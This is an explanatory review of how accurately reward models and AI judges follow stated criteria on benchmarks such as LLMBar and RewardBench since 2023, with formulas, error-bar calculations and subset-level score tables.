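# How well off-the-shelf reward models and AI judges follow stated criteria: benchmark results since 2023

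## Reward models, AI judges and how their accuracy is scored

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers use these scores mainly to train language models and to choose between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training (the policy) becomes more likely to write whatever scores well. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one the user sees. An AI judge does much the same job as a reward model, but it is a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses, without special training.

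Reward models and AI judges stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. That works only if their scores reflect what the user asked for. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three tips. One response gives three dull tips, and another gives five lively ones under neat headings. The first should score higher because it meets the criterion, even though the second looks better. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks from comparisons like this one. Scores range from far below chance to nearly perfect, partly because the benchmarks differ in how they state the criterion and count a success.

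### How the scorers work

A scalar reward model outputs one number without an explanation. It usually begins as an ordinary language model. Developers add a linear layer that returns a single number, often in place of the final layers that would produce text (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, the new layer reads the model's internal state at the last token of the response.

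The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

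loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so pairs in the wrong order add far more to the loss.

These formulas use only the difference between two scores. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score of −14.5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formulas also leave out the reason for a preference. One annotator may have picked a response because it kept to a word limit and another because it was friendlier, but the model receives the same kind of label from both.

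Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy straight from the pairs. The finished policy can still serve as a scorer, because its probabilities define an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β is a positive constant. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The higher score goes to the response whose log probability rose more during training. For example, if one response rose from −46 to −40 and another from −33 to −30, the first scores higher because it rose by 6 rather than 3, even though the trained model still considers it much less probable. The method needs both models, so Lambert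 and colleagues could score DPO models only when the reference model was available.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats an AI judge as a language model combined with a prompt, since the same model can do better or worse under different prompts. The paper's simplest prompt gives the model an instruction and two responses and asks it to choose one without explanation. Other prompts ask the model to reason first or give it rules to apply.

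Generative reward models lie in between. Developers train them to score responses, but they write an assessment before giving the score. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) distinguishes pointwise verdicts ("3 out of 5") from pairwise ones ("Response 1 is better"). A developer can also get a score from a language model without a written critique, by asking it a yes-or-no question about the response and reading off the probabilities of the two answers. Wang and colleagues define their reward as the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Their version that answers at once takes under a tenth of a second per task, while generative models that reason first take more than ten seconds, which greatly slows a training run that needs a score for every sampled response. Generative reward models also overlap with AI judges. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, regard judges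 as a form of generative reward model and expect the two fields to merge.

### Three ways to state a criterion

Often the criterion is only implied by the user's instruction. In each pair of responses in LLMBar, the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, one follows the instruction and the other departs from it, and the plain prompt does not tell the judge to put instruction following ahead of polish.

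A benchmark can also add a checkable constraint to the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) appends sentences such as "Answer without the letter u", and a short program checks which responses comply.

The remaining option is to give the scorer a principle or checklist as a separate input. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the scorer as S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in plain language, Q is the prompt and X is a response. The score should reflect how well X adheres to P. A Bradley-Terry model scores a response given only the prompt, so it has no separate input for P. A developer could paste the principle into the prompt, but the scorer would then process it as another user request.

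When the criterion appears only in the user's prompt, a scorer has to identify it and rank it above fluency, length and tone. An explicit principle sets that ranking in advance, so a model that fails on LLMBar might do better if given the criterion explicitly. Passing LLMBar also doesn't show that a model can apply a rule the user never mentioned, such as a developer's policy on tone.

Most leaderboard scores concern criteria in the prompt, whether implied or added as a constraint. LLMBar supplies 419 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, the section of the original RewardBench that Lambert and colleagues built from trick questions and subtly different responses. When Wang and colleagues published PrincipleBench in September 2025, they described following a specified principle as a feature that earlier public reward-model benchmarks lacked. PrincipleBench has 487 samples. In each, one response fulfils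 a principle such as clarity or absence of repetition and the other does not, and all three human annotators agreed on the labels. Even this test does poorly at separating the ability to follow a stated principle from the ability to judge overall quality. A Bradley-Terry model, with no input for the principle, scored 89.5%, against 91.6% for the best model that takes the principle as input. Presumably the response that is clearer or more accurate is usually also the better one overall, so a model can score well by judging overall quality.

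### Accuracy and chance

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the response labelled correct. Random guessing gives 50%. A score well below that suggests a consistent bias towards the wrong response, which is worse for training than noise.

Malik and colleagues use four responses per prompt, one correct and three wrong, and count a success only when the correct one is ranked highest, so guessing gives 25%. They chose this format partly to leave more room between chance and the strongest models. A score of 40% is therefore clearly above chance on sets of four, but below chance on tests that use pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

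Best-of-4 accuracy cannot be converted exactly into pairwise accuracy, but it limits the possible range. If a scorer has 40% best-of-4 accuracy, then on the other 60% of prompts the correct response loses to one, two or all three of the wrong responses. Its pairwise accuracy, counted over every pairing of a correct response with a wrong one from the same prompt, could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

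AI judges often give several responses the same grade, which complicates scoring their accuracy. When Malik and colleagues have a judge rate each response from 1 to 10, a two-way tie for first place that includes the correct response earns half a point, and a four-way tie earns a quarter. They also have the judge pick the best of all four responses in a single prompt, and they report results from whichever method works better for that judge.

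### Why judges answer twice

A scalar reward model rates each response separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect the scores. A judge that reads both responses in one prompt may favour one because of its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 compares answers from two weaker models and reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped. Most judges in that study favoured the first response.

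Later models still change their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped, though some do so far more often than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on a sample of 1,120 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its verdict on 25.3% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used the summarisation dataset SummEval, Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples, and in 794 of them it chose whichever response came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 samples and favoured one position much less strongly. These are all small or inexpensive models, and the strongest judges of 2026 may behave better.

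Evaluators therefore ask each question twice, with the order of the responses swapped, but they score contradictory answers differently. Zeng and colleagues average the two results. Tan and colleagues mark a contradiction as wrong, but accept one correct verdict and one tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a third convention, which records a contradiction as a tie.

A judge's score depends on how its verdicts from the two response orders are combined. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% if accuracy is averaged over the two orders, but 25% under JudgeBench's stricter rule, which requires a correct verdict in both. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% under averaging and zero under the stricter rule. Wang and colleagues found that the generative model RewardAnything-8B scored 77.1% on JudgeBench with the correct response first, 65.1% with it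 second, and 62.6% when it had to be right in both orders. Averaging would have given 71.1% for the same verdicts.

Averaging accuracy over the two orders can also hide the cause of a score near 50%. When prompted to reason first, Falcon-180B-Chat gave the same preference in both orders on only 12% of LLMBar pairs. A pair counts as half right when the preference changes with the order, so the model's average had to fall between 44% and 56%, however many of its consistent preferences were correct. Zeng and colleagues report the rate of agreement between orders next to accuracy, so readers can spot such cases.

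### How far a score could be off by luck

Many of these test sets are small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, so another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 40% on the 160 precise-instruction prompts of RewardBench 2 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/160), or 3.9 points, which gives an interval of 7.6 points either way. For a score of 50% on the 46 hand-written pairs in LLMBar's Manual subset, the interval is about 14 points either way.

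| Test set | Questions | Example score | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Manual subset | 46 | 50% | ±14.4 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset | 134 | 50% | ±8.5 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | 40% | ±7.6 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 50% | ±5.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 | 60% | ±4.5 |
| PrincipleBench | 487 | 90% | ±2.7 |

The gap between two models' scores is subject to the error in both scores. If only their percentages are public, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With scores around 40% on 160 prompts, two models must differ by almost 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

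Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, and twelve of them score between 37.2% and 46.3% on precise instructions, too close together to rank any two of them from the percentages alone. The percentages also don't show that the leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 66.3%, is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9%, though its lead over all twelve is large enough to be reliable. Even the lowest score on the list, 35.0%, is above chance, since guessing would rarely exceed 32%.

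On the Manual subset, the threshold rises to about 20 points. Lambert and colleagues report scores there of 47.8% for tulu-2-dpo-13b and 45.7% for zephyr-7b-gemma, both DPO models. The scores differ by a single pair, and neither is distinguishable from chance. The 2.1-point difference between the two PrincipleBench scores above is also below the threshold for that comparison, which is nearly 4 points.

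Question-level results make it possible to detect smaller differences between models. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, and Miller recommends computing the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for a significant difference between scores near 40% on 160 prompts drops from almost 11 points to 7.6. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments that pair questions and average over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. Repetition helps only with judges whose answers vary from run to run, and a scalar reward model normally returns the same number every time.

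On small sets, the simple formula's intervals miss the true value too often. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. The correction matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' models scored 100% on absence of repetition, and the simple formula gives an error of zero for any perfect score. The difference is small for mid-range scores. For 40% on 160 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 32.7% to 47.7%, compared with 32.4% to 47.6% under the simple formula.

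The count n must also include only independent questions. Asking a judge twice about 46 pairs does not produce 92 independent observations. Checks of several criteria on one response may not be independent either, because a response that misses one criterion may well miss others. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error.

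## 2023: LLMBar and the first scores below chance

Before LLMBar, researchers mostly tested AI judges on pairs of responses that crowdworkers had compared, and people often disagree about such pairs. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, replaced human annotators with prompted language models and compared the models' judgments with people's. A single person matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Some pairs had no right answer. In one example from the AlpacaFarm data, the task is to write a yes-or-no question. One response is a question about whether you had lunch, and the other is about whether you attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction, but the lunch question is labeled as better.

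Zeng and colleagues wanted every pair in LLMBar to have a clear right answer. Of its 419 pairs, 100 are "natural" and 319 adversarial.

The researchers drew the natural pairs at random from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a collection of 15 preference datasets. They read each pair and fixed or discarded any without an objectively better response. For example, one prompt asked for "The trees were covered with snow" to be inverted, which could mean several things. They changed the prompt to ask for a syntactic inversion and rewrote one response as "Covered with snow were the trees," so the other response, which negates the sentence, is now plainly wrong. This editing made the natural set cleaner than ordinary preference data, so scores on it are probably somewhat higher than they would be on ordinary data.

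### Four kinds of adversarial pair

For the adversarial set, the researchers took instructions from three public collections (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT) and looked for wrong responses that would seem better than the right ones. The four subsets differ in where the wrong response comes from.

Neighbor, the largest subset with 134 pairs, uses an answer to a different instruction as the wrong response. For each instruction, a text-similarity model finds the most similar other instruction in the same collection, with a similarity cap to exclude paraphrases. The wrong response is the collection's answer to that neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. The right response usually comes from a small model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. In one pair, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The right response is just "96", while the wrong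 one explains the general formula in two tidy sentences and never gives the number.

In the 92 GPTInst pairs, GPT-4 writes the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answers it. For instance, when a user asks about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", the wrong response fluently explains "bigger fish to fry". GPT-4 often swaps one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than the Neighbor pairs.

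For GPTOut (47 pairs), the researchers gave GPT-4 the original instruction and asked it to write a response that seems correct but is not. Most attempts were either correct or obviously bad, and the researchers discarded them. In one of the remaining pairs, a user asks for a nickname, and the response labelled incorrect is "Nickname". The response labelled correct asks the user for an interesting fact first. That label is easier to dispute than the others quoted here, because the preferred response does not supply the nickname the user asked for.

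The researchers wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves. In one, a user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response is "There was an independence referendum." The wrong response is a paragraph that describes Catalonia's location, language and economy, and the tensions over its independence movement, but never mentions the vote. A judge that rewards detail will choose the wrong response.

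### The filter and the manual check

Many candidate pairs were too easy, so Zeng and colleagues filtered them using four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with at least four wrong verdicts. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed any with a doubtful label. They corrected the cube pair, for example, because LLaMA-7B had originally answered 144.

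To check whether the pairs had clear answers, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data independently judged a sample. They agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 86% to 98%) and 18 of 20 natural ones. These figures measure agreement between experts, not accuracy against the labels, but agreement this high would be unlikely if the adversarial pairs were mostly ambiguous.

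### Scores with the plain prompt

Five language models served as judges, using the plain prompt that asks only for a verdict. The researchers also tested three scorers trained on preference data. Two are AlpacaFarm reward models, one trained on human preferences and the other on preferences simulated by language models. The third, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, was trained on preferences from Reddit and compares two responses directly.

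| Scorer | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 51.1% | 66.8% | 62.8% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% | 55.3% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 17.9% | 29.3% | 43.6% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
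| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, simulated labels | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 31.1% |
| SteamSHP | 63.5% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 31.1% |

All eight scorers beat chance on the natural pairs. On the adversarial pairs only GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did, and five of the other six chose the wrong response about two-thirds of the time. ChatGPT (79.0%) and PaLM 2 (82.0%) scored similarly on the natural pairs but almost 29 points apart on the adversarial pairs. Zeng and colleagues found that the judges' scores also differed little on three older test sets, including MT-Bench.

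The adversarial average gives the four subsets equal weight, although Neighbor has almost three times as many pairs as Manual. Weighting the subsets by number of pairs lowers GPT-4's score to 71.2% and ChatGPT's to 27.7%. With 319 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so every score in the table except Falcon's is clearly different from 50%.

ChatGPT's errors on Neighbor were also consistent. Its accuracy and agreement rate between orders imply that it chose the right response in both orders on 6 of the 134 pairs and the wrong one in both orders on 92. Its verdict changed with the order on the remaining 36. GPT-4 was right in both orders on 79 pairs and wrong in both on 41.

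Falcon looks better than ChatGPT mainly because order affected its verdicts more. Averaged over the adversarial subsets, Falcon changed its verdict on about 60% of pairs when the responses swapped places, which pulled its score towards 50%. It was right in both orders on about 17% of pairs and wrong in both on 22%. ChatGPT was right in both orders on about 9%.

The low scores of the trained scorers matter most for RLHF, but all three scorers are early examples and were already weak on the natural pairs. Lambert and colleagues later ran many more reward models on the same 419 pairs.

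### Written rules helped GPT-4 but not ChatGPT

Zeng and colleagues also tried adding three rules to the prompt. The judge should first consider whether the output carries out the instruction precisely, and only then consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. An output should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The judge should avoid bias, such as letting the order of the outputs affect its choice.

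| Judge | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules and reasoning | With rules, own questions and own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7% | 65.2% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 47.6% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 32.6% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 32.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 38.9% |

With the rules, GPT-4 rose by 7.7 points and ChatGPT fell by 1.4, a change too small to be meaningful. The two models were probably failing for different reasons. A rule that puts the instruction first can help a judge that detects a violation but still prefers the more polished response, but not one that fails to detect the violation at all.

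The subset scores fit this explanation. GPT-4 gained 14.5 points on Neighbor, where the wrong response answers a visibly different question, and only 1.1 points on GPTOut, where GPT-4 itself wrote the wrong response, which was intended to hide its fault. But GPTOut is small, so chance could easily have masked a gain of several points there.

When GPT-4 had to write a short explanation before its verdict as well as follow the rules, its accuracy was 76.6%, against 80.8% with the rules alone. That gap is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that reasoning hurt. PaLM 2's accuracy fell by 10 points, which is less likely to be noise. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations often leaned even more towards the response that looked better on the surface. They did not test reasoning without the rules, so its effect on the plain prompt is unknown. Later judges that reason at length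 before a verdict do much better than these 2023 models did with brief explanations.

Two other additions worked better. In one, the judge first writes up to three questions about the instruction. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's questions included whether the output gives exactly three tips and whether it includes nothing else. In the other, the judge writes its own answer and uses it as a reference. With the rules and both additions, GPT-4 reached 82.8%, still well short of the experts' 95% agreement, and ChatGPT reached 38.9%. The self-written questions are an early form of the checklists that later benchmarks supply.

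Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to rate responses against a written rubric, scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs, slightly below chance. Its rubric covered following the instruction honestly and described each score from 1 to 5. When Prometheus also received a reference answer from GPT-4, it scored 59.7%.

When GPT-4 rated each response separately on a scale of 0 to 9, it scored 74.0% with the plain prompt and 80.8% with the rules. These scores are almost the same as in direct comparison, so the pairwise format does not seem to be the problem either.

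### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

To do worse than random guessing, a scorer must follow some cue that points towards the wrong response. A simple model captures this:

accuracy = d + (1 − d)s

Here d is the share of pairs in which the scorer detects the violation and therefore chooses correctly. In the remaining 1 − d, it chooses by surface quality (length, tone, formatting and detail), and s is the share of those pairs in which the better-looking response is correct.

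If surface quality carries no information, s is 50% and accuracy cannot drop below 50%, even when d is zero. Adversarial pairs lower s, say to 20%. A scorer that detects a third of all violations (d = 1/3) then gets that third of the pairs right, plus 20% of the rest from surface quality, for a total of 47%. It scores below chance despite having some ability to judge instruction following. In general, accuracy is below 50% whenever d is less than (0.5 − s)/(1 − s), which is 37.5% in this example.

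One accuracy figure cannot determine both d and s, but it does limit d. Since the second term is never negative, d cannot exceed the accuracy. ChatGPT's accuracy was 32.0%, so it detected at most 32% of the violations in the adversarial pairs. If s was 20%, it detected 15%. For GPT-4, d was between 46% and 73% if surface quality favored the correct output at most half the time.

Under the same model, a judge that detects few violations can still score fairly well on natural pairs. If ChatGPT detected between none and 32% of the violations there too, surface quality must have favoured the correct output in 69% to 79% of the remaining pairs for it to score 79.0%. That is plausible for ordinary data. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and outputs containing lists 69% of the time. A scorer that always chose the longer response would match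 about 62% of those human preferences without reading the instruction. SteamSHP's 63.5% on the natural pairs is hardly better, although the relabelled LLMBar pairs may not favour length to the same degree.

A smaller experiment in the LLMBar paper makes it possible to estimate d directly. Zeng and colleagues took instructions with one helpful and one unhelpful response, then added a prefix that asked for an unhelpful response. The responses stay the same, but the right answer flips. If surface quality pointed the right way in a share s of the undetected pairs before, it now does so in a share 1 − s. Adding the two accuracies gives:

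[d + (1 − d)s] + [d + (1 − d)(1 − s)] = 1 + d

So if the judge detects violations equally often under both instructions, d is the sum of the two scores minus 100%. The scores below are for the prompt with rules, and the last column is their sum minus 100%.

| Judge | Normal instruction | Unhelpful response requested | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
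| ChatGPT | 99.2% | 20.3% | 19.5% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 97.5% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 99.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

All five judges are nearly perfect with the normal instruction. When the instruction changes, LLaMA-2 still chooses the helpful response almost every time, so its 99.2% under the normal instruction came from a preference for helpful text that happened to match the instruction. Requests for deliberately bad answers are rare, and training for helpfulness may make them unusually hard for a chat model to act on. The pairs were also filtered against ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's score may be too low.

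The model treats a judge that detects a violation and then disregards it as not having detected it, so d can rise when a prompt merely changes the judge's priorities. It also leaves out verdicts that depend on the order of the responses, which pull s towards 50%, and false alarms, in which a judge sees a fault in the correct response.

False alarms may explain GPT-4's results on a set of addition problems. For each problem, one response works in base 9, and the other works in base 10 while claiming to use base 9. With the rules prompt, GPT-4 scored 21.3% when the instruction called for base 9 and 63.9% when it called for base 10. The two scores add up to less than 100%, which is impossible for any value of d. When the prompt included GPT-4's own questions and a reference answer, it scored 93.5% and 94.4%, so it could do the checking when the prompt guided it to.

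### Did the filter cause the result?

The researchers kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT. On every pair that passed the filter, at most half of the eight ChatGPT verdicts were right, so the filtering judges could not have averaged above 50% on the surviving candidates. The final tests used different prompts, and manual edits changed some pairs, but ChatGPT's 32.0% is still weak evidence of how it would do on pairs chosen without its help. Zeng and colleagues note that the filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT.

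Earlier work shows what to expect if the filter alone explained the below-chance scores. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter out the easy questions from four test sets. Scores generally fell for all the models, and nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the filter. They also looked at ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, for which people wrote questions designed to fool a particular model. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, it scored well below chance. Most other models scored near chance, and the largest DeBERTa models did better.

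Three models besides ChatGPT also scored well below 50% on LLMBar, though they should have scored near 50% if the filter had only exploited quirks of ChatGPT. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which took no part in the filtering, scored 32.6%, about the same as ChatGPT. SteamSHP, which was trained on Reddit preferences, scored 31.1%. The AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human labels scored 38.0%, or 37.0% when weighted by pairs, which is still far enough from 50% to rule out chance.

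The other AlpacaFarm reward model is weaker evidence because it is not fully independent of the filter. Dubois and colleagues generated its training labels with 13 simulated annotators, four of which ran on ChatGPT, and Zeng and colleagues took their filtering judges from the same project. On Neighbor, this reward model scored 17.9%, the same as ChatGPT, while the one trained on human labels scored 38.1%. The 20-point gap on 134 pairs is too large to be luck. Some of it may come from preferences the model learned from ChatGPT, in which case the filter made the test harder for this model too.

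Scores also depended on how the researchers built the pairs. LLaMA-2 and both AlpacaFarm reward models scored between 51% and 60% on GPTOut, even though those pairs also went through the filter. They failed mostly on the other subsets, especially Neighbor and GPTInst, where a capable writer had answered a different question. GPTOut has only 47 pairs, so its individual scores are rough, but LLaMA-2's drop from 55.3% there to 19.0% on Neighbor is far beyond the margin of error.

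Filtering can also leave a test with questions that are hard because their labels are doubtful. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models selected more of the questions that human annotators disagreed on. LLMBar's manual check guarded against this, and the experts' 95% agreement suggests that it worked.

A subtler version of the objection remains. ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and the reward models may share a bias toward long, polished text. Filtering against ChatGPT would then select pairs in which polish is misleading, which would lower s for every scorer with that bias, and it would remove violations that are easy to detect. Scorers not used in the filter would also do badly, more because of how the pairs were chosen than because of their general ability. Testing this requires pairs that never went through such a filter.

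The LLMBar paper includes 89 such pairs in an appendix. Zeng and colleagues again paired a LLaMA-7B response with the stronger reference response to the same instruction. They then used a program to search for a checkable constraint that the weaker response happened to meet and the stronger one did not, such as having exactly 23 words or leaving out the letter f. They added the constraint to the instruction and stated that it took priority over the quality of the response. Finally, they selected pairs by hand to make sure the texts were meaningful. They describe filtering the unhelpful-response pairs against ChatGPT but mention no such filtering for these pairs.

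With the rules prompt, GPT-4 scored 46.6% on these pairs, Falcon 37.6%, ChatGPT 28.1%, LLaMA-2 21.3% and PaLM 2 19.1%. Of the paper's 30 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-4 with its own questions and reference answer exceeded 50%, at 55.6%. PaLM 2 scored above chance on the filtered adversarial pairs but far below chance here, so a scorer can fall well under 50% even on unfiltered pairs. The design still favours the wrong response, since a stronger writer produced it. Language models are also particularly weak at counting words and checking for letters, so they may detect these violations less often than violations of meaning.

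*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent test that also removes the difference in surface quality. It pairs similar instructions, much as Neighbor does, but uses the human-preferred response to each one and does not filter the pairs with a judge. For example, one question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and its partner asks about additive models. For the first question, a reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" above "red, green, and blue". Both responses are good answers to their own questions, so neither should look better on average.

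Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% across four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing, even though they had trained on data from the same four sources. The majority vote of three human annotators (the paper's authors) reached 82.8% on a sample of 100. If surface quality favours neither response (s = 50%), these scores imply that the reward models detected about 7% of the mismatches and the annotators about 66%. In that case, the simple model predicts that a scorer that rarely detects violations will score near chance rather than far below it, as the reward models did.

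## 2024: Chat Hard and open reward models on the same pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested only three scorers trained on preference data. In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI launched *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for the reward models used in RLHF, with a public leaderboard. Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 scorers on it. The benchmark covers chat, safety and reasoning, and its Chat Hard section reuses every LLMBar pair.

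### What the 456 pairs contain

Chat Hard combines LLMBar's 419 pairs with 37 from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 had graded the answers of many chatbots. In each MT-Bench pair, the right response had a grade of 7 or 8 and the wrong one a 5 or 6. Lambert and colleagues checked these pairs by hand and kept GPT-4's preference if there was some reason for it. In most of the pairs, the two responses differ mainly in style, such as length, so these 37 pairs are a weak test of whether a scorer follows a stated criterion.

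Every pair counts equally towards the section score, so the 319 adversarial pairs make up 70% of it, the 100 natural pairs 22% and the MT-Bench pairs 8%. The Neighbor subset alone accounts for 29%.

Chat, the easy counterpart to Chat Hard, has 358 pairs. Many pair a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. Of the 81 scorers in the full results, 26 scored above 95% on Chat and only two scored below 50%. On Chat Hard, none scored above 81% and 35 scored below 50%.

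SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl was tested in both studies, so comparing its scores gives a check on the method. It got 26% of the adversarial pairs right here and 28% in the LLMBar paper, with every pair weighted equally in both figures.

### What a score of 57.2% can hide

The table gives results for six open models. The last column pools the four adversarial subsets, weighted by number of pairs.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | All adversarial |
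|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| UltraRM-13b | 96.4% | 58.6% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 53.2% | 43.5% | 47.0% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 95.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% | 51.1% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% | 42.6% |
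| Starling-RM-7B | 98.0% | 45.8% | 80.0% | 31.3% | 23.9% | 48.9% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

The paper's appendix gives UltraRM-13b a lower Chat Hard score of 55.5%, and Starling-RM-7B 45.6%, presumably from a separate run.

Starling-RM-34B looks slightly better than chance on Chat Hard. Its percentages correspond to 34 of the 37 MT-Bench pairs, 91 of the 100 natural pairs, and 42, 36, 36 and 22 correct answers on the four adversarial subsets:

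Chat Hard: (34 + 91 + 42 + 36 + 36 + 22) / 456 = 261 / 456 = 57.2%

Adversarial pairs only: (42 + 36 + 36 + 22) / 319 = 136 / 319 = 42.6%

The margin of error on the second figure is 5.4 points, so the model did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. The natural and MT-Bench pairs lifted its overall score above 50%. Among the adversarial pairs, it got 76.6% of the GPTOut pairs right but only 34.5% of the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, in which the wrong response answers a different instruction. Averaging the four adversarial subsets equally, as the LLMBar paper did, would give 48.7%, which would look like random guessing.

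Tulu-2-DPO-13B scores 58.3% on Chat Hard, almost the same as Starling-RM-34B, but it is 16 points worse on natural pairs and 40 points better on Neighbor. A developer choosing between them for training on stated criteria would learn almost nothing from the two overall scores.

A scorer that got all 137 non-adversarial pairs right and guessed on the adversarial ones would average 65%. Only 12 of the 81 scorers did better.

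AI judges in the same study had the same weakness. Claude 3 Opus scored 90.0% on natural pairs and 32.8% on Neighbor, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.5% and 14.9%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.4% on Chat Hard overall but 53.0% on Neighbor. Judges' scores also vary between studies, probably because of different prompts or model versions. *RevisEval* (2024) reported Chat Hard scores of 80.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79.2% for GPT-4o, while Lambert and colleagues had reported 70.4% for GPT-4o.

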